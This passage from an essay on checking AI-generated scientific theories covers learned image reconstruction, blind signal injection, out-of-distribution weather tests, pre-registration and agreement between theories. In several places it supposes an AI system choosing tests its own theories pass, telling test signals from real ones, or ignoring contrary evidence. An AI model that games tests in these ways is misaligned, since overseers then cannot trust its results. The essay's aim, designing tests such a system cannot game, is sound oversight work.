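Anyone who knew that w was 0.2 could work backwards to the 6, much as physicists can correct for a particle tagger whose efficiency they know. But a neural network has no single w. Its assumptions may affect one kind of image strongly and another weakly, and nobody chose them.

A well-documented example comes from a phone camera. In March 2023 a Reddit user shrank a picture of the Moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it until the craters disappeared, and displayed it on a computer screen. The user then photographed the screen with a Samsung phone from across a dark room, and the photo showed surface detail that the picture no longer contained. Samsung explained that its camera software recognises the Moon and uses deep learning to enhance the details. This kind of error is hard to notice because the added craters look realistic. If the real Moon had lost a crater,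 the phone's photos might well have still shown it.

Similar errors occur in medical imaging. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams used machine learning to reconstruct brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements. Some images contained structures absent from the full scans, including a false blood vessel. The organisers could identify these errors because they had the full scans, but a laboratory that uses AI to observe something for the first time would have no equivalent reference to check against.

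Instruments can give false results without AI. Galileo's telescope made stars look like disks, but the disks didn't depend on what he believed, and anyone with a wider telescope could make them shrink. When a trained model reconstructs an instrument's data, its errors are biased towards its training examples. If those examples came from the AI that produced the theory, or from simulations that assumed the theory, the errors will favour it.

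### What people can check

The Reddit user exposed the phone by showing it something he knew had no craters. Scientists can test an instrument the same way by injecting signals. Physicists measure how LIGO's mirrors respond by driving known noise into the electromagnets, as Buchli and colleagues describe. Test signals can also be injected secretly, as in September 2010, when a few people added a fake merger to the data from LIGO and its European partner Virgo. Their colleagues knew that such tests were possible, but they analysed the signal for six months and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake.

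People testing a reconstruction should inject some signals that contradict the theory, because a system that always reports what the theory predicts will pass every test whose signals agree with it. If the software invents a feature in 2% of cases, they need about 150 injections for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The AI that produced the theory mustn't be able to tell which signals are tests. The method's main limit, which Galileo also ran into, is that people can inject only signals they think of.

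A second instrument that works on a different physical principle can catch errors nobody thought of. In August 2017 LIGO and Virgo recorded the merger of two neutron stars, and a satellite picked up a burst of gamma rays about 1.7 seconds later. The satellite had no mirrors to control and no interferometer to calibrate, so it was very unlikely to share a fault with the other detectors. This kind of check isn't always available, because mergers of black holes, which make up most of LIGO's detections, generally give off no light that anyone has seen.

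Keeping the raw data lets others reconstruct the image later with conventional software or a network trained on different examples. This would have worked for the phone and the brain scans. It doesn't help if a learned trigger has already discarded the important readings. A learned controller affects the raw data themselves, so an observatory also needs to record the controller's commands.

People can also compare a new tool with an older one built without AI. This works best for things both can detect, but the new instrument is valuable for detecting what the old one can't. One of the simulated designs for neutron-star mergers is 4.1 times as sensitive on average as the retuned Voyager. It could therefore detect events about 4.1 times as far away, in a volume about 69 times as large, and the older design could confirm only about one in 69 of them. A few strong events detected by both would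 be enough to show that the new detector measures strength correctly, but they would be weaker evidence that its faintest signals are real.

### Independence at each step

The table assumes that an AI system has proposed a theory and a laboratory is building a new instrument to test it.

| Step | AI's role so far | Risk of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | People chose the frequency bands | Moderate if the producing system chooses where to look |
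| Derivation of the prediction | Not part of these projects | Moderate, though there is no published answer to aim for |
| Design and building of apparatus | Simulated detectors only | Small: a bad design mostly loses sensitivity |
| Calibration | People supply the known inputs | Small if this continues |
| Operation and data selection | One learned controller, for well over an hour in total | Moderate: moving a mirror can imitate a signal |
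| Data reduction | Learned reconstruction, in phones and medical research | Large |
| Statistical inference | Works from the reconstructed data | Large if the error bars ignore the pull of the training examples |
| Interpretation | People judge what a new signal means | Moderate: nobody knows the new instrument's quirks yet |

A laboratory could therefore accept an AI-designed instrument if people choose what it is sensitive to, calibrate it with their own inputs, and reconstruct the results without the AI that produced the theory. The laboratory would keep most of the benefit, because the gains in sensitivity come from the hardware.

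A new instrument provides a test whose answer the AI can't look up, but only until the first results appear. Astronomers first saw the phases of Venus in 1610, so a theory written in 1611 could have included them from the start. To get the full value of a new instrument, a laboratory should get the theory's predictions in writing before switching the instrument on.

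## Do tests under untried conditions expose theories that only fit known data?

A laboratory can get a result that nobody has published by using an existing instrument at a higher temperature, pressure or particle speed than anyone has tried. Two theories that agree everywhere people have measured may disagree outside that range, and a measurement there can show that at least one of them is false. Experiments on learned models show that a model can fit known data very well and still fail under new conditions, although a dispute over weather forecasts shows that it can be hard to tell which conditions are really new.

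### Two formulas for heat

An ideal hot object gives off radiation at every frequency. Classical physics leads to the Rayleigh–Jeans formula for its intensity at frequency ν and absolute temperature T:

B = 2ν²kT / c²

Max Planck's formula of 1900, which is the correct one, is

B = (2hν³ / c²) / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Here c is the speed of light, and k and h are constants. Dividing the first formula by the second leaves only one quantity, x = hν/kT:

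Rayleigh–Jeans / Planck = (eˣ − 1) / x

At 1,500 kelvin and a frequency of 300 gigahertz, x is 0.0096 and the ratio is 1.005, so an experimenter would have to measure the intensity to better than half a percent to tell the formulas apart. At 600 terahertz, the frequency of blue-green light, x is about 19 and the Rayleigh–Jeans value is 11 million times too high, so even a crude light meter could reveal the error.

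Wien's formula, which failed in Berlin in 1900, has the opposite weakness. It is Planck's formula without the "− 1", so its ratio to Planck's is 1 − e⁻ˣ. At 600 terahertz the two formulas differ by about 5 parts in a billion, but at 300 gigahertz Wien's value is only 1% of Planck's. Physicists who measured only at high frequencies could have improved their instruments for decades without finding the error.

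Planck wrote his formula after hearing about the long-wavelength readings, so those readings were a fair test of Wien's formula but not of Planck's. Testing Planck's formula required further measurements.

### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws

A model can predict its data almost perfectly without learning the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. The simulation followed Newton's laws, but the network received only positions and learned to predict the next one. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

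The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a formula-searching program to find how the predicted forces depended on the two masses and the distance between them. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The program found a different formula in each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. With a comparison model that was given the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the program found the correct law every time.

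Part of the failure may come from the data. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly changes its path. The mass shows up mainly in a slight wobble of the star. Jupiter shifts the Sun by about 0.005 of the Earth–Sun distance, but the training data recorded positions in steps of about 0.014 of that distance, so the network would have had trouble working out the mass. That can't explain a law of gravity that leaves out distance.

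This experiment tested the network on a new task, not under new conditions. It still shows a weakness in the usual check on a learned model, which is whether it can predict data held back from training. The held-back solar systems were new to the network, but they came from the same simulation as the training data and had the same range of orbits. The failure is not inevitable. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits after its designers had built his laws of motion into it.

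Language models pose a further problem because they can recite Newton's law from memory. NewtonBench, a set of tests released in 2025, avoids this by altering known physical laws and having AI agents work out the altered versions through simulated experiments. Success shows some ability to find a law, but it is not evidence for any theory about the real world, since the people who wrote the simulation already know the answer.

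### A weather model that had never seen a strong hurricane

Weather forecasting provides the clearest test of new conditions. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on records from 1979 to 2015, with and without the strongest tropical storms. They measured a storm's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms.

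The first version used all the data. The second left out every record with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. The third left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms, to test whether having less data mattered. The fourth left out strong storms only in the North Atlantic, and the fifth only in the western Pacific. The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points, making 25 models, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

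The versions trained on all the data and on data with random removals both forecast the storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The version trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. Its predicted pressures fell more slowly as they approached 988 hectopascals and barely got below 980, whereas the real storms fell below 970. When its forecast started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

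The model forecast a believable Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in its output showed that the forecast was wrong. Its scores for global weather and weaker storms were about as good as the other versions', so anyone who checked only those scores would have trusted it.

The training data contained equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help, presumably because different processes drive those storms. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms tested. Whether conditions are new to a model therefore depends on how the relevant processes behave, which the range of pressures in the training data doesn't show.

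### Are record temperatures untried conditions?

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues seemed to extend this result to ordinary weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind at a place broke its record for that month, including 162,751 heat records. Three leading AI models did worse on these cases than the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data.

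Two replies in October argued that the comparison was unfair. The AI models gave a single forecast each, and their training rewarded them for predicting the average of all the ways the weather might develop, which smooths out peaks. Suppose the possible temperatures for a day form a bell curve around 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The ideal forecast of this type is then 38 °C. On days that turn out hotter than 40 °C, the temperature averages about 41 °C, so the forecast is about 3 degrees too low on average. On days above 42 °C, it is nearly 5 degrees too low. Even an ideal forecast of this type would therefore produce errors that grow with the margin.

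Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the AI system WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI systems still scored better on the probability and size of records. Checking the forecasts against weather station readings gave similar results.

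Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles and found a similar advantage for heat and cold at almost every margin by which records were broken. For wind, the advantage shrank as the margin grew and as forecasts reached further ahead.

These replies are convincing about forecasting records, but they don't overturn the hurricane experiment. A record temperature for May in one town may be ordinary for July, or for a town further south, and the AI model's training data includes plenty of such temperatures. Sun and colleagues set a much harder test by removing strong storms across the whole tropics from the training data. However, they tested only one model, which is now old, so their expectation that others would fail in the same way is still partly a guess.

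*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a counterexample, a rainstorm generator called StormGen. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, and the model still produced storms in the excluded range. Its task was easier than forecasting, because the developers specified that the storm should be extreme. Generating a plausible storm is also different from predicting what a particular storm will do.

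### When the reference has the same fault

Most of these studies compare forecasts with a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The usual one, ERA5, is also the main training data for AI weather models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that these models generally rely on physics-based models for training data, starting conditions and evaluation.

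ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical storms, so a model that reproduced ERA5 exactly would get a perfect score against it and still underestimate those winds in real hurricanes. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 178 tropical storms and found that FGN, the AI model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. FGN still predicted peak winds that were too weak, even though its developers had trained it further on other data with stronger winds. The researchers suspect that ERA5 still influences its forecasts.

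When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-evaluated the single forecasts for 2020 and changed only the reference data, the ranking of the models sometimes reversed. Extreme weather may test a theory under new conditions, but the test is not independent if the record of what happened shares the theory's errors.

### Making the test independent

Testing a theory under untried conditions, like testing it with a new instrument, protects against foreknowledge because there are no data yet for an AI system to fit. Withheld data offer less protection because it can be hard to tell whether the system has already seen them. Sun and colleagues could be sure what FourCastNet had seen only because they trained it from scratch, which took about a week on four specialised chips for each of the 25 models. A laboratory can't train a large language model from scratch, and may not know whether an obscure paper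 in the training data already reported the result.

This protection works only if somebody other than the producing system chooses the conditions. A system that has learned to propose theories that pass tests may also learn to propose tests that its theories pass, without any intention to deceive. Asking a second AI system for suggestions may not widen the choice much. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 12 leading models suggest hypotheses that extended published papers. In materials science, ten suggestions from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6. The models suggested hypotheses, not tests, but choosing a test also depends on imagining how a theory could be wrong.

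Choosing test conditions at random is a good alternative where measurements are quick. If a theory fails in a tenth of the conditions a laboratory can reach, one random measurement has a 10% chance of finding the failure, ten have a 65% chance, and 29 have a 95% chance, assuming the failure is large enough to detect. If the theory fails in only a hundredth of the conditions, a 95% chance takes about 300 measurements. Where each measurement takes months, people should look for the conditions in which rival theories disagree most, as the heat formulas do at high frequencies. AI can suggest conditions for this search as long as people can still choose others.

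The prediction also has to be on record before anyone makes the measurement. Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry in which AI systems must file every hypothesis before any simulation or automated experiment. Medicine already requires something similar for clinical trials. The extra work discourages researchers in other fields, but an AI system could file its hypotheses automatically. A laboratory that wants to keep a prediction secret could file a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that others can later check against the full text.

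A useful entry gives the predicted value with its uncertainty, the auxiliary assumptions, and the results that would count as failure. The registry also has to show how many theories came from the same system, because a system that files enough different predictions can cover every possible result, so that one of its theories is certain to pass. That success would not be evidence for the theory, but it would look impressive to someone who saw only the successful entry.

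Finally, the result has to come from an experiment or observation, even though simulating the new conditions is quicker. A simulation of heat radiation that used only classical physics would produce the Rayleigh–Jeans result at every frequency, including those where that result is wrong by a factor of millions.

### Conditions out of reach

Some untried conditions can't be tested yet. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared AI climate models trained on past weather. The models reproduced the climate of 1979–2024 about as well as a conventional physics-based model, although some underestimated the warming. Under conditions outside their training data, their predictions diverged from one another. For a much warmer climate, nobody can find out which model is closest without waiting decades. Waiting doesn't help much in cosmology either because, as Grosso and colleagues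 note, there is only one universe to observe and nobody can rerun it under different conditions.

Other conditions require new apparatus, which AI may help to design. An existing instrument can also become unreliable in a new range. A thermometer that is accurate between 0 and 100 °C may be wrong at 1,500 °C, and if no trusted standard exists at that temperature, somebody has to extrapolate the calibration. An AI system might do so using the same mistaken assumption as in its theory.

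The system that produced a theory may also have better information than its overseers about where the theory is weak. People can pick test conditions at random or pick ones where rival theories disagree, but either way they choose only from conditions they have thought of. If the theory fails only in a strong magnetic field and nobody has thought of varying the field, neither method will find the failure. An overseer can ask the system where its theory is most likely to fail and test there first. The answer may be useful, but a theory that passes the tests the system suggested still needs tests that it didn't suggest.

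### Independence under new conditions

The table assumes that an AI system has proposed a theory and a laboratory is testing it outside the range of existing data.

| Step | What changes under new conditions | Risk from the producing system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | Many possible conditions, few of them informative | Large if the system chooses; small if people or chance do |
| Derivation of the prediction | No published result to aim for | Small if the prediction is specific and on record |
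| Design and building of apparatus | Often an existing instrument, pushed further | Small |
| Calibration | Trusted standards may not reach the new range | Moderate |
| Operation and data selection | Correct readings may look like faults | Large if learned software discards them |
| Data reduction | Learned software is outside its training range too | Large |
| Statistical inference | The criteria for failure are already fixed | Small |
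| Interpretation | People can blame a failure on the unfamiliar conditions | Moderate |

Data reduction needs the most care, because learned software could shift a surprising reading towards its training examples, as the hurricane model did with unfamiliar storms. A laboratory should therefore use conventional methods to process raw readings from outside the old range, even if it uses learned software everywhere else.

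When a theory fails under unfamiliar conditions, its defenders can blame the conditions. James Jeans knew that the classical Rayleigh–Jeans formula failed at high frequencies, but suggested that the radiation had not had time to reach equilibrium. AI agents may be worse at accepting a refutation. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. People should therefore decide before the test what counts as failure and how much of the theory to give up if it fails. They may not need to give up all of it. Radio astronomers still use the Rayleigh–Jeans formula because it is simple and very nearly right at most of their frequencies.

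## Is agreement across different sciences evidence when AI writes the theories on both sides?

Precision measurement, new instruments and untried conditions all test a theory against observations, while unification tests theories from different sciences against each other. If two theories give different values for the same quantity, at least one is wrong. If they arrive at the same value independently, both become more credible. When one AI system writes both theories, disagreement still reveals an error, but agreement is weaker evidence because the system can make the theories agree whether or not they are true.

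### Kelvin against the geologists

Kelvin's 1862 paper *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* started from the fact that the ground gets warmer with depth, by about 1 °F every 50 feet. He assumed that the Earth had once been molten, had solidified, and had since lost heat only by conduction through rock. On that assumption the temperature gradient near the surface becomes gentler with time, and its present value gives the age:

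t = T² / (πκG²)

T is the temperature of melting rock, G is the gradient, and κ is how quickly heat spreads through rock, estimated from ground temperatures near Edinburgh at about 400 square feet a year. t is 98 million years if T is 7,000 °F and 200 million years if T is 10,000 °F. Kelvin admitted that nobody knew much about very hot rock, so he widened the range to 20 to 400 million years.

Many British geologists assumed the Earth was far older. In *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted* (1865), Kelvin attributed to them the belief that its surface had stayed much the same for "millions of millions of years". Radioactive dating now puts the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years, which is 11 times Kelvin's upper limit but less than a hundredth of a million million years. The two sides did contradict each other, and both were wrong if Kelvin described his opponents accurately.

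A contradiction does not show where the mistake is, and for decades this one favoured Kelvin. In a note added to his paper in 1889, he wrote that most leading geologists had probably come to share his view that the Earth's volcanic energy was running down. By 1895 he had cut his estimate of the Earth's age to less than 40 million years, according to *Lord Kelvin Model* (Carr, 2021).

The physicist John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, found the fault that year. If the Earth's interior is fluid enough to circulate, it keeps bringing heat up towards the surface, and the temperature gradient there stays steep for much longer. John Lienhard of the University of Houston recounts that Perry assumed a solid shell 30 miles thick over a well-stirred interior and got an age of two or three billion years. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* argues that the missing circulation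 was the real flaw in Kelvin's estimate, though people often blame his ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside.

Radioactivity mattered more as a way to date rocks. Radioactive atoms decay at the same rate in hot and cold rock, so a wrong belief about the Earth's interior could not affect the dates.

### Perrin and the number of atoms

The best-known case of agreement concerns Avogadro's number, N, the number of atoms in 4 grams of helium. In the early twentieth century some scientists still doubted that atoms existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin answered them with 13 ways of determining N, three of which came from his own experiments, according to *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*. Seven of the 13 are:

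| Phenomenon | What the experimenters measured | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Resistance to flow | 6.2 |
| Resin grains in water | How their number falls with height | 6.8 |
| Resin grains in water | How far they wander | 6.9 |
| The blue sky | Its brightness compared with the Sun's | 6.0 |
| Heat radiation | Its spectrum | 6.4 |
| Charged particles in a gas | Their electric charge | 6.8 |
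| Radium | The helium it produces | 6.4 |

All 13 values lay between 6.0 and 7.5, and the modern value is 6.02.

The methods have little in common. Water molecules jostle a floating grain, and Albert Einstein had shown that

N = RTt / (3πηa x²)

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the water's viscosity, a the grain's radius and x² the average squared distance it moves in one direction in time t. In one of Perrin's series, grains with a radius of 0.212 micrometres had an x² of about 50 square micrometres after 30 seconds, which gives 6.6 × 10²³.

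The radium method does not involve water, grains or viscosity. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger found that a gram of radium emits 34 billion particles a second, each of which becomes a helium atom. Rutherford and Bertram Boltwood collected the gas and found that the radium itself produced 39 cubic millimetres per gram each year, improving on earlier measurements by James Dewar. Dividing the number of atoms produced in a year by this volume, and scaling up to 4 grams of helium, gives 6.2 × 10²³ atoms. A similar measurement with polonium gave 6.5 × 10²³.

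If atoms did not exist, there would be no reason for measurements of drifting resin grains and of radium to give the same value for Avogadro's number.

### Why agreement counts

In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), the philosopher Wayne Myrvold used probability theory to explain why such agreement is evidence. He says a theory unifies two findings if, assuming the theory is true, you can learn something about one from the other.

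His main example is Mars, which takes 1.88 years to go round the sky and appears to move backwards every 2.14 years. In Copernicus's system, Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, so the second number follows from the first: 1 / (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14. In a basic Ptolemaic system, an astronomer could set the two numbers separately.

Myrvold's result, which he writes with logarithms, amounts to this:

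combined likelihood ratio = LR₁ × LR₂ × (M if the theory is true / M if it is false)

LR₁ and LR₂ are the likelihood ratios of the two findings taken separately. M is how many times more often the findings occur together than they would if unconnected. Timothy McGrew reached a similar account in the same year, and *On a Bayesian Analysis of the Virtue of Unification* (2022) compares the two.

Suppose each of two methods could have given any of 20 distinguishable values, and neither value favours the theory by itself. If the theory is true, the values must match, so M is 20. If it is false and nothing else connects the methods, the values match only by chance, so M is 1. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the theory.

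A shared author affects the denominator of the fraction. If something other than the theory's truth would also make the values match, M is large even when the theory is false, and agreement is much weaker evidence. *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) shows that hypotheses about a common cause fit the same scheme, and "the same system wrote both theories" is one such hypothesis.

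### When the author is the common cause

Geikie (1902), a geologist, lists three arguments Kelvin made for a young Earth, based on the Earth's heat, the slowing of its spin by the tides, and the age of the Sun. They drew on different parts of physics and all limited the time available to geologists, but they came from the same man. His limits for the ages of the Earth and the Sun were both much too low, because he left out circulation inside the Earth and did not know about nuclear fusion in the Sun. In both cases he assumed that the processes he accepted were the only ones.

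An AI system could do this on a larger scale. If one system had written Kelvin's theory of cooling, a theory of how fast rocks form, and the auxiliary assumptions needed to compare them, all three might give 100 million years because the system had picked up that figure from the literature, or because it had adjusted the assumptions until the numbers matched. The match would show that the system's claims are consistent with each other, which can be true of false theories too.

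Let s be the probability that a shared author makes two false theories agree. In the example with 20 possible values, false theories match with probability s + (1 − s)/20. If s is 0.2, the likelihood ratio of a match falls from 20 to about 4, and if s is 0.5, it falls to 1.9. Adding more sciences hardly helps if the same system writes those theories too. Agreement among seven theories has a likelihood ratio of 64 million if separate authors wrote them, but at most 2 if one system with an s of 0.5 wrote them all. Nobody has measured s for a real system.

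Using several systems lowers s only if they make different mistakes. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links shared failures to how similarly the models generate their answers.

William Whewell, the nineteenth-century philosopher who named this kind of agreement "consilience", thought that a false theory fitted to one class of facts could not exactly match a different class. But he required the agreement to be "unforeseen and uncontemplated". Agreement between AI-written theories may not meet this condition, because a language model trained on the literature of both sciences can predict the agreement before it writes either theory.

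Ptolemy built the agreement into his finished system with a rule that tied each planet's motion to the Sun's, so the system linked Mars's two numbers as firmly as Copernicus's did. Myrvold gives both systems the same credit for the match. But Ptolemy could have chosen many other rules, and his theory without the rule gave no reason to expect this one, so the system with the rule was less probable to begin with. Two theories joined by a bridge that an AI system has tuned should be given a lower initial probability for the same reason. People can make this correction only if they know how many bridges the AI tried.

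Some evidence suggests that AI systems can agree for a better reason. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained neural networks from different random starting points to predict the motion of simple physical systems. Each network could combine 172 mathematical terms. A network trained only on a weight on a spring predicted the motion well but used 42 terms, while the textbook law needs one. As the researchers added more systems, the networks tended to converge on similar theories, close to one of the two standard formulations of mechanics, though they sometimes split into groups.

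More varied data narrowed the choice of theories, as it does for human scientists. This gives some support to treating agreement between AI systems as evidence. The support is limited because the researchers had built into every network the idea that a single function governs the motion, and the data came from physics they already knew, so some of the agreement was there from the start.

### Contradictions still count

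Disagreement between two theories reveals an error even when the same AI wrote both. If one theory puts the Earth's age at 98 million years and another requires several billion, one of the theories or an assumption linking them must be false, no matter who noticed the conflict. Anyone who compared the five different laws of gravity from Vafa and colleagues' network could have seen that something was wrong without knowing Newton's law.

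People can also check a reported contradiction more easily than they can find one, so an AI system is useful for the search. But it shouldn't be the only one searching, because an author can miss their own mistake, as Einstein did in his doctoral thesis. The thesis gave a formula for how suspended particles thicken a liquid. When Jacques Bancelin measured the effect in Perrin's laboratory in 1910, his results did not fit the formula. Einstein rechecked his calculation and found nothing wrong, so he asked a colleague, Ludwig Hopf, to check it, and Hopf found the mistake. The corrected formula gave an Avogadro's number of 6.56 × 10²³, much closer to the values from other methods.

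When an AI system wrote both theories, its failure to find a contradiction between them is weak evidence that they are consistent. If the system would report 30% of the contradictions in its own work, a report of no contradiction is only about 1.4 times (1 / 0.7) as likely when the theories are consistent as when they contradict each other. The system can also quickly remove a contradiction by rewriting one of the theories. People should therefore keep dated copies of both theories from before anyone compared them, and count each later change as a new assumption that needs its own test.

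### Separate teams, one number

Agreement regains its value as evidence when the theories on both sides involve the same quantity and different teams measure it, each with its own apparatus and analysis. It then matters much less who wrote the theories, because an AI can't make the measurements agree by writing a false theory that says they will.

Counting independent methods takes care, even in Perrin's case. Several of his values relied on the same kind of resin grain, so a mistake about the grains' size would have shifted them together. Einstein suspected such a mistake when Perrin's results came out higher than the one from heat radiation, and the two men never settled the matter. The radioactive values relied largely on one count of particles. Grouping the values by what they shared leaves about seven independent methods, which is still plenty given the figure of 64 million above.

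Close agreement can also be luck. In 1909 Perrin's preferred value for Avogadro's number was 7.05 × 10²³, and a calculation from Rutherford's particle count and an early measurement of helium gave 7.1 × 10²³. Perrin pointed out that the calculation was made after he had published, so it could not have influenced him, even unconsciously. The two values agreed to within 1%, but both were about 17% too high, so their agreement was poor evidence for the number's second digit even though it was good evidence for atoms.

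That calculation's author could have known Perrin's value, although nothing suggests it influenced him. Today a laboratory can prevent this by having each team seal its result until all have finished. The teams also need data-reduction code that doesn't come from the same language model.

### Records older than AI

Some measurements are certain to be free of AI's influence because people made them before AI existed. Harvard's observatory holds about half a million photographic plates of the sky, the oldest from the 1880s. If a theory implies that a certain star flared up in 1905, somebody can check the plates from that year.

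Older records can reveal very slow changes. Babylonian astronomers recorded a total eclipse of the Sun on a clay tablet in 136 BC. If the Earth had always turned at its present rate, the Moon's shadow would have missed Babylon by nearly 50 degrees of longitude. The day has lengthened by roughly 2 thousandths of a second per century, and the Earth's rotation has fallen more than three hours behind a steady clock since the eclipse. Physicists attribute most of this to the tides, so the Babylonian record can test a theory about the Moon and the oceans.

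AI may have learned from these records even though it did not shape them. An AI system that has read about the Babylonian eclipse can fit its theory to the date, just as it can fit one to the muon's magnetism. The best records for a test are those that nobody has scanned, transcribed or discussed in print, and people need to choose and read them without help from the system that produced the theory. If a tablet is damaged, a historian may use a theory of the Earth's rotation to work out which eclipse it describes. Historians then can't use the tablet to test that theory, and the same problem arises if an AI system fills in the missing words.

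Old records also tend to measure something slightly different from what a new theory needs. Before Einstein published his formula, the physicist Exner reported that grains in water moved about 1.6 times as fast at 71 °C as at 20 °C. Einstein's theory gives 1.7. Perrin noted that the theory could not have influenced Exner but treated the match as only a hint. Exner had tried to trace each grain's path, which is far too jagged to follow, so the speeds he reported were much too low.

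### Where the route is weakest

The strength of this evidence depends on how the theories were produced, whereas in the other three routes a reading from properly protected apparatus means the same thing whoever wrote the theory. Two papers with a matching number could be strong support if strangers wrote them but close to worthless if one AI system wrote both, and a reader may be unable to tell which from the papers alone. The table assumes that one system wrote both theories and the bridge.

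| Step | What the comparison needs | Risk of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | A quantity that both theories predict | Large: the system can pick one on which they already agree |
| Derivation of the prediction | A value from each theory, and a bridge | Large: one author on both sides |
| Design and building of apparatus | Two different instruments, or old records | Small with separate teams |
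| Calibration | Separate standards | Small, unless both teams use the same one |
| Operation and data selection | All relevant results, including awkward ones | Large if the system selects from the literature |
| Data reduction | Separate software | Moderate; large if one model writes all the code |
| Statistical inference | The chance that false theories would match | Large: nobody knows s |
| Interpretation | A judgement about why the values match | Large if the system supplies the explanation |

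Steps that use apparatus are the safest, but comparing only the written theories skips them. Agreement between AI-written theories can still help researchers decide which shared quantity to measure first.

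## What has caught errors in AI-produced science so far?

The four routes expose a false theory by measuring something. People found most of the known errors in AI-produced science with less effort, by rereading the data, repeating the analysis or opening the log files. These checks can show that an AI system's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence, but they help much less when the conclusion does follow and the evidence is misleading.

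### Five drugs tested on liver cells

Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. According to Google DeepMind, he picked two candidates based on his reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped. Two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped liver cells regenerate.

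This is weak evidence that the AI system chooses drugs better than Peltz does. If two of the five drugs work, randomly assigning three of the five to Co-Scientist and two to Peltz would give Co-Scientist both working drugs 30% of the time. The company also chose this case to illustrate its product.

The test was a good one because, by the company's account, AI took part only in choosing what to test, and any mistake that Co-Scientist had picked up from the literature could not affect how the cells responded. One of Co-Scientist's ideas failed, as did both of Peltz's. The two successes don't show that Co-Scientist's explanations were right, because a drug can stop scarring through a mechanism that nobody proposed.

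### New compounds that were not new

In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds in a few weeks. The list of compounds to try came from calculations. Machine-learning software proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. To find out what had formed, A-Lab shone X-rays at each product and recorded the diffraction pattern, a set of peaks whose positions depend on how the atoms are arranged. A machine-learning program then compared this pattern with known patterns and with patterns calculated for the predicted compounds.

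Outside chemists, including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London, reanalyzed the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that the automatic fits were often poor. They also objected to the predictions, which gave each element its own positions in the crystal. In real materials two elements often share the same positions at random, and the disordered version of a predicted compound is often one that chemists already know. An ordered crystal usually produces a few extra peaks, but these can be weak, and an automatic fit may score well even when they are missing from the pattern. The Berkeley team accepted that a person could have fitted the patterns better but defended A-Lab as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

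*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, cites the dispute as a sign of how much "success" in such a laboratory depends on identifying the products reliably. The case is also the clearest real example of a shared error. The list of compounds to make and the patterns used to recognise them both relied on the assumption that atoms are neatly ordered, much as both of Tycho's steps relied on the wrong solar distance, so running the robots for another month would have repeated the mistake.

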